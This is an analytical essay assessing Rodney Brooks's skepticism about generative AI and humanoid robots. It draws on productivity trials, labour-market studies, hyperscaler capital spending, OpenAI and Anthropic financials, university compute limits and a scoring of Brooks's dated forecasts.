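Tests of models can't show what happens when people use them at work. For that, researchers need to compare the same kind of work with and without AI. The best-known trial comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The researchers measured the effect as

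S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19 percent longer when programmers could use AI. The estimate is rough because the study had so few participants, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had predicted before starting that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast a reduction of nearly 40 percent.

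The slowdown was a poor reason to expect the same elsewhere. The programmers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines, and fewer than half the programmers had used the main AI tool before. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster. The programmers' mistaken belief is more important for Brooks's argument. Skilled people used the tool on their own work for hours and still thought it had helped when it had slowed them down. This is a better example of the overestimation he describes than most of the experiments with the general public.

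METR repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers, newer tools and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that returning programmers were 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people in the study.

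Programmers who refuse to give up a tool clearly like it, but so did those in the first trial. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April, asking how much more valuable their output had become as well as how much faster they worked. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

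The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to quickly build an interactive display of their data, which would have taken much longer without AI but isn't very important to their project. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

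### A trial with other office workers

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) describes one of the largest trials of generative AI outside programming. The trial covered more than 6,000 employees at dozens of large companies over six months. Half of the employees, chosen at random, got an AI assistant built into their email, document and meeting software.

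Employees given the assistant spent, on average, well over an hour less on email each week. They seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers' explanation is that one person can change how they answer email, but changing a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. This resembles Brooks's 2017 complaint about researchers who forget that a new system has to fit into existing operations. His point applies to software as much as to machines.

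The trial can't show what the employees did with the time they saved, or whether the companies earned more. It also tested an early assistant that drafted and summarised text. Today's agents can carry out whole tasks, and a company that uses them well might not need some of its meetings.

### Why higher output need not mean fewer workers

Suppose AI lets each worker produce g times as much, and the employer passes the whole saving on to customers as lower prices. How much more the customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the price falls by a factor of g, they buy g^ε times as much. The number of workers needed changes by a factor of

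g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

If output per worker doubles and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, the employer needs about 29 percent fewer people. Employment stays the same if ε is 1 and rises by 41 percent if ε is 1.5. Companies may want far more software when it costs half as much, but they probably don't want twice as many tax returns. A trial that measures the gain in output per worker (g), even perfectly, therefore can't show whether jobs will disappear.

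The formula applies only if people still do part of every job. If an AI system can do all of a job, customers can buy more without the employer hiring anyone. The most ambitious promoters have this case in mind, but neither of the work tests comes close to showing it. Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on these tests would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

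### Employment records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to generative AI. The researchers used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, on millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do, and tracked employment in each by age. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

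A company in trouble might cut all kinds of staff, so the researchers compared occupations within the same company in the same month. The drop among young workers remained, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. It was much weaker where people use AI to help them learn or improve their own work. Both findings would be expected if AI were the cause.

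But they don't rule out other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped when interest rates rose, and they may have cut junior programmers first. The decline also began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when the models were much weaker and few companies had reorganised any work around them, so it probably has at least one other cause.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which appeared shortly before Brooks's essay, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to generative AI, including teachers, journalists and programmers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users. By the end of 2024, any average effect was smaller than about 1 percent. Users reported saving roughly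 3 percent of their working time.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Danish researchers mainly followed people who already had jobs, so their estimates of pay and hours would miss graduates who weren't hired. The American study covers a group that depends on new hiring, and its data run into mid-2025. Danish employers also had less reason to cut staff if chatbots saved workers only 3 percent of their time. Both results could be right if AI had changed little for most workers by then but had made some companies slower to hire beginners.

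Becker and colleagues note that studies of generative AI at work have tended to find the largest productivity gains among beginners. Employers may respond by hiring more beginners, because they are now more useful, or by having experienced workers use a model to do the beginners' tasks.

Layoffs are easier to count, but the counts depend on the reasons employers choose to give. Goldman Sachs has found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may prefer not to mention it. The total also leaves out people who quit and weren't replaced. But even if the true number were ten times higher,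 AI would account for only about 3 percent of layoffs.

Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. AI has also created jobs in construction tied to data centres, which the bank estimates employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would have predicted. In November 2026 American unemployment was 4.0 percent, but hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 from the month before. Luis, the reader who told Brooks that companies were already replacing people with AI agents, was right, but these figures do not show the widespread job losses he feared.

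### AI-written code at Anthropic

AI companies use their own products more heavily than almost anyone else, so their records may offer an early view of what other employers will see. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

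The 90 percent is a share of code, which is very different from a share of labour. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 percent of her time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to colleagues. If a model takes over all the writing at no cost in time, she can finish her old work in 60 percent of the time. In general, if AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, the whole job becomes

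1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. With s at 0.4, even an infinitely fast model gives a gain of only 1.67 times. To get much more, the company has to let AI do part of the planning and reviewing as well.

Producing 45 times as much code does not mean doing 45 times as much useful work. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can produce longer code that does the same thing, and METR's survey suggests that people also use AI to build things of little value. An engineer carefully reading 45 times as much code would have no time for anything else, so Anthropic must be relying on automated tests and models for much of the checking.

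Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which is closer to a measure of labour. The estimate rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If it is even roughly right, AI went from writing code to leading a substantial part of the work within six months, much faster than Brooks's view of deployment would suggest.

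None of these figures shows how many engineers Anthropic would have employed without Claude. A growing company can use AI to get more done with its current staff, and may hire more people because each has become more valuable. A company whose customers don't want more of its product has a stronger reason to cut staff. Software work is also unusually easy to hand over to AI, because a program can run the code and check whether it works. There is no equivalent test for a lawyer's advice or a designer's floor plan, and the person who signs the work still has to check it.

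## Spending, company valuations and what universities can afford

Brooks ends the essay by predicting that people will regret the capital they have put into both technologies. His figure of "tens of billions" of dollars from big companies was right for generative AI when he wrote it but is now far too low. For humanoid robots, it was probably much too high. Investors who backed the leading AI companies around the time of the essay have made large gains, at least on paper, but those companies have since promised to spend more than they can cover without much higher revenue.

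### Capital spending on data centres

Capital spending is what a company pays for things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion.

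The companies don't disclose how much of this is for AI, as Epoch AI notes, so analysts estimate it. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* puts AI at about 75 percent of the 2026 total. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) counts everything the companies spend above their 2022 level, before the boom, as AI spending. A rough version of this method can use 2023 as the baseline instead. The five largest spenders spent about $157 billion that year, judging by CreditSights' growth rates.

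| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Amount above the 2023 level | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $251 billion | $94 billion | 37% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $259 billion | 62% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | $563–583 billion | 78–79% |

The 2026 result is close to the CreditSights estimate. The 2024 result is probably too low, because some of the 2023 spending was already for AI and the 2023 figure includes a fifth company, Oracle. But "AI" here includes systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos, so the amount spent on generative AI is smaller by an unknown amount.

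The estimate works out to about $23 billion per company in 2024, which fits Brooks's "tens of billions", and more than $140 billion in 2026.

The companies used to pay for this spending easily out of their earnings, but that is changing. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash they generate minus their capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the latest quarter, although a European fine and a build-up of inventory contributed to Google's shortfall. Epoch AI had pointed out that free cash flow would reach zero or below if spending kept growing on trend.

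S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that capital spending relative to depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out, was already higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom. It also concluded that the build-out did not yet have the fragile financing of that period. But that assessment predates the companies' third-quarter accounts, and some newer arrangements are hard to see in the spending totals. Meta owns only a fifth of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that should cost $41 billion. It will rent the buildings, and in Louisiana it has guaranteed the other investors' returns if it doesn't renew the lease.

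### What big companies spend on humanoids

The only evidence Brooks gives for the humanoid half of his claim is hiring, which can't support a figure that large. A company that employed 1,000 robotics engineers at a total cost of $500,000 each would spend $500 million a year, and it would need 20,000 of them to spend $10 billion. Tesla is probably the large American company most committed to humanoids, and its capital spending in 2025 was about $8.5 billion for cars, batteries and computing as well as robots.

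Brooks gave a much lower figure four months later. CleanTechnica's *Roboticist Warns of Robot Bubble* (2025) quotes the opening of his dexterity essay, where he puts the money going into humanoids at "hundreds of millions, or perhaps many billions of dollars". That range is easier to believe than the earlier figure. Large companies' spending might reach tens of billions if it included the chips and general AI models that robots also use, but then the same money would be counted in both columns of Brooks's table.

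### Billion-dollar valuations before a product

Brooks was right about startups. When investors buy part of a private company, the valuation is

valuation = amount invested / share of the company received

so $2 billion for one-sixth of a company values it at $12 billion. Nobody has paid $12 billion, and the figure can overstate what the company would fetch, because new investors often negotiate the right to get their money back before anyone else does.

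Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, intends to sell nothing until it has built a safe AI far more capable than people. Reuters reported a valuation of $5 billion within three months of its founding, and the Financial Times reported $32 billion in April 2025. The company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, left in mid-2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first round in July 2025, at a $12 billion valuation. That October it released Tinker, a service for adapting open models, but by January 2026 three of its founders had left for Meta or OpenAI.

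The robotics company Figure reached a valuation of $2.6 billion in February 2024, a month after it announced its agreement with BMW and well before its robots did regular work there. In September 2025 it raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. The valuation of Skild AI, which makes control software for many kinds of robot, rose from $1.5 billion in July 2024 to over $14 billion in January 2026. Thinking Machines supports the most extreme part of Brooks's claim, but these two companies don't, because neither was at the seed stage when its valuation first passed $1 billion.

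Brooks's warning did not stop investors from funding these companies' later rounds. The higher valuations show that later investors were more optimistic than earlier ones, not that Brooks was wrong.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

Revenue is better evidence, and it has risen sharply since the essay. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, so it was reasonable to doubt that the company would ever earn a return. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to press reports on its share prospectus cited in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*.

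The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, using figures mostly from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from press reports on documents for its investors, and Anthropic's come from its filing.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
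| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted margins leave out share-based pay, which is a real cost to the existing owners. Some reports give OpenAI's loss as $10.9 billion because they include $2.6 billion of this pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable either. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. That may exaggerate Anthropic's lead in revenue, but it shouldn't affect the operating losses much, because Anthropic subtracts the cloud companies' share as a cost.

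Anthropic's business is much healthier than its reported losses suggest. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of notes that convert into shares. Suppose a company owes an investor a note that will convert into 1 percent of its shares. If the company's valuation rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the company must record a $2 billion loss although it has spent nothing. Tully (2026) calculates in a Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, that Anthropic generated about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of the year after capital spending. It earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

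Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing put it at risk. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent, or $441 billion. That is six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic doesn't owe the money all at once, and if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year. But growth had already slowed from 144 percent the quarter before. If customers leave, Anthropic will have much less room to cut spending than a company that rents computing as it needs it.

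Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price of $83 a share, which Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) describes as above the expected range, valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Fortune, however, had mentioned a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion three weeks earlier. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

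OpenAI is in a weaker position. According to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), it cut a planned $30 billion funding round to $20 billion and its minimum valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and still had difficulty finding buyers. It has also delayed its stock listing until 2027. Some of its investors complained about unclear figures, and its revenue figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI told them that it ended September with annualised revenue of about $50 billion. If that means September's revenue times twelve, three more months at the same rate would bring in $12.5 billion. Its forecast of $35 billion for the whole of 2026 leaves only about $12.6 billion for the last quarter. Either OpenAI expected almost no growth after September, which would be surprising given its forecast of $105 billion for 2027, or "annualised revenue"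 includes something that ordinary revenue doesn't.

### What would count as regret

Brooks gives no test for regret, so it helps to separate the companies that build data centres from the people who buy shares. A builder has reason for regret if the equipment earns less than it cost, including what the money could have earned elsewhere. The yearly income needed, after running costs, is

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

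where C is the cost, r is the return the owner requires, and L is the number of years the equipment lasts.

Google recently put 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If the four companies spend $570 billion on AI in 2026 in the same proportions, and the buildings last 20 years, that investment has to earn about $108 billion a year to return 10 percent. If the servers and networking equipment are obsolete after three years, it has to earn about $172 billion a year.

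OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $108 billion a year. Only part of that goes to the four companies, and it also has to cover electricity and the data centres they built in earlier years. But they also sell AI services to many other customers and use AI in their own products. Current revenue probably doesn't justify the spending, but another year or two of fast growth could. Meta looks most at risk because it has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare computing capacity.

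The companies doing the building stand by their spending plans, but this is weak evidence that the money is well spent. An executive who believes that falling behind would be worse than overspending would do the same even if returns looked poor. In October Meta raised the lower end of its spending plan, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion only because suppliers were late. Amazon, when asked about the cost, answered "We can fund this plan" and expects to spend more in 2027.

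For an investor, the return since an earlier round is roughly

multiple = (new valuation / old valuation) × (1 − d)

where d is the fraction by which newly issued shares have diluted the investor's stake. Anthropic's valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months before the essay. At $1.5 trillion, and with dilution of 25 percent for the sake of illustration, someone who bought then has about 18 times their money. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion the same month, and even the reduced target would be four times as much. These investors have no reason for regret yet, though many have not sold their shares. Someone who bought Anthropic at its opening price of $111.50 was down about 13 percent by the end of the first day.

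Warnings that AI share prices could fall have become common since Brooks wrote. In October 2025 the Bank of England said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that shares in AI companies looked particularly stretched. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI shares had fallen broadly by December 2026, and that one investor told the Financial Times the "air has come out of the bubble".

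Even a crash would not show that Brooks was right about the technology. Cisco made much of the equipment that carried the internet, but its share price did not regain its March 2000 peak until December 2025. iRobot, Brooks's former company, sold tens of millions of robots and made the robot vacuum an ordinary household appliance. But cheaper competitors took its market, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan that left its shareholders with nothing. Conversely, early investors who sell in time can get rich from a technology that disappoints.

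One fair way to test his forecast would be to check in 2030 whether the big companies have written off a large part of the data centres they built in 2025 and 2026, and whether shares in AI companies bought in those years have done worse than an index fund bought on the same day.

### Humanoid makers and China's warning

Humanoid companies have much less revenue relative to their valuations. Unitree's humanoid revenue was only about $120 million in 2025, and Figure's $39 billion valuation is more than 300 times that amount. Anthropic listed at about 22 times its own annualized third-quarter revenue.

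Some robot companies have listed their shares or are preparing to, while others have failed. Unitree began pricing its shares for a Shanghai listing in 2026. UBTech has been listed in Hong Kong since December 2023. In 2024 it lost about 1.16 billion yuan on revenue of 1.3 billion, much of which came from products other than humanoids. Aldebaran, the French company behind Pepper, went into receivership in June 2025, a month after Brooks's essay appeared. K-Scale Labs, a California startup that had taken orders for a cheap open-source humanoid, closed that November.

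In the same month, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoids. It said the country had more than 150 makers, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries, and that a flood of similar machines could crowd out research. The market was too small for that many makers. Even if China's smaller makers had sold every humanoid that its three largest didn't in 2025, they would have averaged fewer than 20 sales each.

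The commission was worried about too many companies making the same thing, not about whether humanoids would ever work, and China continues to support the industry. Still, its warning fits Brooks's forecast. Most of those 150 companies will probably fail or merge even if humanoids succeed, and their investors will lose money. His prediction of regret is more convincing for humanoids than for generative AI, because customers already pay the leading generative AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year.

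### What universities can still do

Brooks says that academics can't compete with big companies in generative AI or humanoid robots. He is plainly right about the largest language models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Academics were turning instead to open models that companies had already trained.

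Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the computing they had, then measured what such equipment could do. They calculated that four A100 chips could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, in 18 days, which a university group can manage. Pythia's developers had used 64 chips for three days, so better software had cut the total chip time by more than half.

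It can't manage the next few steps. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text. Pythia-1B needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, for 300 billion pieces of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or some 21,000 times as many. Even if the model fitted on them, the same four chips would take about a thousand years.

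Brooks's argument is weaker for robots, where people's time is the main expense. Suppose an hour of demonstrations costs $50, including the operator's wage and the equipment. Nine hours, more than Physical Intelligence usually needed for a chore, would cost $450. The half a million hours used to train Generalist's GEN-1 would cost $25 million. So a laboratory can easily afford to teach a robot one task, but can't afford to collect the general experience that let the companies' robots learn new tasks so quickly.

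Universities have partly solved this problem by sharing data. Twenty-one institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot for Open X-Embodiment, which began in 2023. In 2024, a group led by Stanford and Berkeley researchers used most of this data to train OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on 64 chips for 14 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $43,000, which a research grant could cover. The company Physical Intelligence also helped by releasing the weights of its first model, π0, in February 2025, so other groups could start from that model instead of paying to train their own from scratch.

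The hardware has also become cheap. Stanford's ALOHA, a two-armed system for recording demonstrations by remote control, cost under $20,000 in 2023, and hobbyists can now build a small arm called the SO-100 for little more than $100 in parts. In 2024, researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute developed a handheld gripper that records demonstrations without a robot. Generalist later used this approach, with its own devices, to collect its half a million hours of demonstrations, which academics couldn't have afforded.

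## How Brooks's own forecasts have turned out

On 1 January 2018, more than seven years before the essay, Brooks published three tables of dated forecasts about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. The results make his doubts about humanoid robots more credible, but they support his doubts about generative AI much less, because his overly pessimistic forecasts have usually been about software.

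### The forecasts and his marks

Brooks labels his dates in three ways. NET 2030 means something will happen no earlier than 2030, BY 2030 means it will have happened by then, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. A few forecasts have both an earliest and a latest date. For example, he expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

When a date arrives, he marks the forecast as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. After five years, he had given himself 14 marks for accuracy across the three tables, one for pessimism and his first for optimism (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). In 2025 he added the mark "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have arrived early but isn't quite what its makers had promised.

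The tables on cars and on robotics and AI contain 39 dates, and by July 2026 Brooks considered 23 of them settled. Judging by his comments, he thinks he got 19 of those right. He thinks he was too pessimistic about how soon venture capitalists would want more from a startup than deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He thinks he was too optimistic about conversational software with a long memory, which he had expected by 2025, and about freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars, which nobody is building. He gives no clear verdict on one forecast about driverless taxis.

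An outside reading of the same 23 dates is less flattering.

| Outside reading | Dates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the date has passed | 8 | No driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 |
| Marked early, very likely right | 5 | No robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks before 2028 |
| Hard to score | 5 | Press stories about the limits of deep learning |
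| Depends on a definition | 4 | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning by 2027 |
| Wrong | 1 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 |

The forecasts that are hard to score mostly concern what journalists, academics or investors would come to think. One of them, that academics would start grumbling about deep learning by 2017, was not really a forecast. That year had already ended when Brooks posted the table, and he commented beside the entry that this was already happening.

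### Forecasts that are hard to get wrong

Eighteen of the 23 settled dates are "no earlier than" dates, which are wrong only if something happens too soon. Brooks's forecast about a robot lifting an elderly person out of bed, for example, is right whether that first happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who had written "not for ten years" beside every ambitious idea in 2018 would have scored about as well. Only one settled forecast, the one about conversational software, committed him to a machine that people would be using by a given year.

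A "no earlier than" forecast is more impressive when it had a real chance of being wrong. The best example is Brooks's forecast that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Critics called it too pessimistic, and the trend in late 2022 seemed to support them. The share was 6 percent and sales were growing by 68 percent a year, and three more years at that rate would have brought the share to about 28 percent. Brooks kept his date, and the share was still under 8.5 percent in 2025. Congress ended the tax credits for buyers that September, which helped his forecast somewhat.

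He was also right about Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In January 2023 he wrote that it was losing $5 million a day and was decades away from profit. General Motors shut it down in December 2024.

Brooks gave five of the 23 marks before the forecast's date had arrived. Two of those dates are weeks away, and their marks are almost certain to hold. He was less careful with his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July he reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in 2027 to reach 50. By November it was already in about 15, so it now has to grow slightly more than threefold. If it triples again, as it did this year, it will be in about 45. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a much smaller margin than he expected.

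### Changed definitions

The forecast Brooks got wrong was that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He declined to mark the forecast wrong because remote staff sometimes help the cars.

Brooks set that condition in January 2019, before any such service existed, so he did not invent it to save the forecast. He wrote then that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But by his own account, Waymo's remote staff only advise the cars and don't directly control the steering or brakes.

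In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the condition for his forecast about 50 cities to count services that use remote help. That was generous, since it made the forecast easier to prove wrong. But if remote help is acceptable there, he can't use it to defend his forecast about 2032. His better defence is that Waymo often chooses the stopping place itself. In August he complained that a car had left him somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support. Most people would still call the service a taxi, despite that annoyance.

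Two smaller marks also depend on definitions. Brooks says no driverless taxi service with fixed stops began in a major city before 2021, but Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in 2020. He also says no dedicated driverless vehicle was delivering packages in a major city before 2023. That mark depends on whether a pizza counts as a package, because in April 2021 Domino's and the robotics company Nuro began delivering pizzas to some customers in one Houston neighbourhood in a small vehicle with no room for a driver.

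The most important case is Brooks's forecast that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He now says that LLMs were that thing, and that he was lucky with the date. But LLMs are deep learning, and in January 2026 Brooks described them as built on the same sort of networks, with many more layers. In January 2022 he had applied a stricter test, noting two or three candidates "all coming out of the now tradition of deep learning" and concluding that nothing completely new had appeared. By that standard the forecast is still open, with a year left.

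Brooks may have judged his forecast about conversational software too harshly. He predicted that an agent that remembers long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repetitive patterns would be in use by 2025, and he says LLMs still lack a proper memory of events. But in April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. The memory is crude and chatbots have recognisable habits of speech, yet an outside judge could reasonably count the forecast as correct.

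### Too hopeful about machines, too gloomy about software

Brooks has usually been too optimistic when predicting that something physical would happen by a given date. He expected sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but Blue Origin, the only company then flying tourists, paused its programme in January. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022. SpaceX did so in 2020, but Boeing took until 2024. He expected some city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, and now says that forecast is in grave danger. He gave SpaceX twice as long to land cargo on Mars as the company had given itself, and has called even that date "way too optimistic".

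These mistakes make his doubts about humanoids more credible. In 2018 many readers thought him a pessimist about hardware, but most of it has progressed even more slowly than he expected. Some of the mistakes were about spaceflight and city planning, though he had also hoped for more progress in robotics by now. He expected governments to respond to ageing populations by funding basic research on robots that can hold a person up, and they mostly haven't.

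His record on language models is much worse. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that they "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off as people found it hard to build real products with them. A year later he called them the next big thing. In January 2024 he also warned, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), that "yet another AI winter" might be just around the corner and that people should prepare. An AI winter is a period when interest and funding collapse. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have roughly tripled their capital spending since that warning. He did hedge with "may". Neither warning had a date, so he has never had to grade them.

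One explanation is that Brooks has built and sold robots for decades but has no comparable experience with language models. He accepts that knowing a field matters when forecasting it. In January 2026 he congratulated himself on leaving Bitcoin's price out of his 2018 forecast tables because he knew nothing about the subject. He seems to have forgotten forecasting in a January 2023 post that all existing cryptocurrencies would lose their remaining value. Bitcoin cost less than $17,000 at the time and passed $100,000 within two years.

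### Five forecasts for the decade to 2036

Six weeks before the essay, Brooks posted five forecasts about what will have happened by 1 January 2036. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* repeats them, and they cover many of the same topics as the essay. Their only date is the end of the period, so whether anyone can prove them wrong depends on the wording.

| Subject | Forecast | What would count against it |
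|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly | A general-purpose quantum computer that does valuable work |
| Driverless cars | Only Waymo and Zoox, owned by Amazon, will determine whether they succeed in the US | A third company with a large driverless service |
| Humanoid robots | Their hands will be "pathetic" beside human ones, and walking models will be unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanism | Safety approval for a conventional walking humanoid to work within reach of people |
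| Neural computation | Researchers will have several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons but no clear winner | A clear winner, or no serious candidates |
| LLMs | Models that can explain which data led to an output will be key, and companies will compete over ways to control models | Wide, trusted use of models that can't explain this |

Brooks's forecast about driverless cars is the easiest to prove wrong. His forecast about robot hands is the hardest, because he allows that dexterity may "improve markedly" and still be "pathetic". He could make it testable by using the task from Johansson's laboratory, in which a person takes out a match and lights it in seven seconds. The forecast would be wrong if a robot on sale in 2036 could do the same with an unfamiliar matchbox in ten seconds.

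The safety forecast has a loophole in the phrase about new mechanisms, since almost any improved joint might qualify. A company could also let people and robots share a floor without making a walking humanoid safe to stand beside. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Brooks in an email that the company's Digit will stop and sit down before a person can touch it. Brooks printed the whole email below his January 2026 post, although it contradicts several of his twelve objections to humanoids as they apply to Digit.

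Part of Brooks's forecast about LLMs already looks doubtful. The links in Google's Gemini, which he takes as an early sign of models explaining their output, don't show which training data shaped the model's weights. People use AI widely anyway, and programmers rely on assistants that can't trace the code they generate to its origins. His prediction that companies would compete over ways to control models has been much more accurate, but it was also fairly safe.

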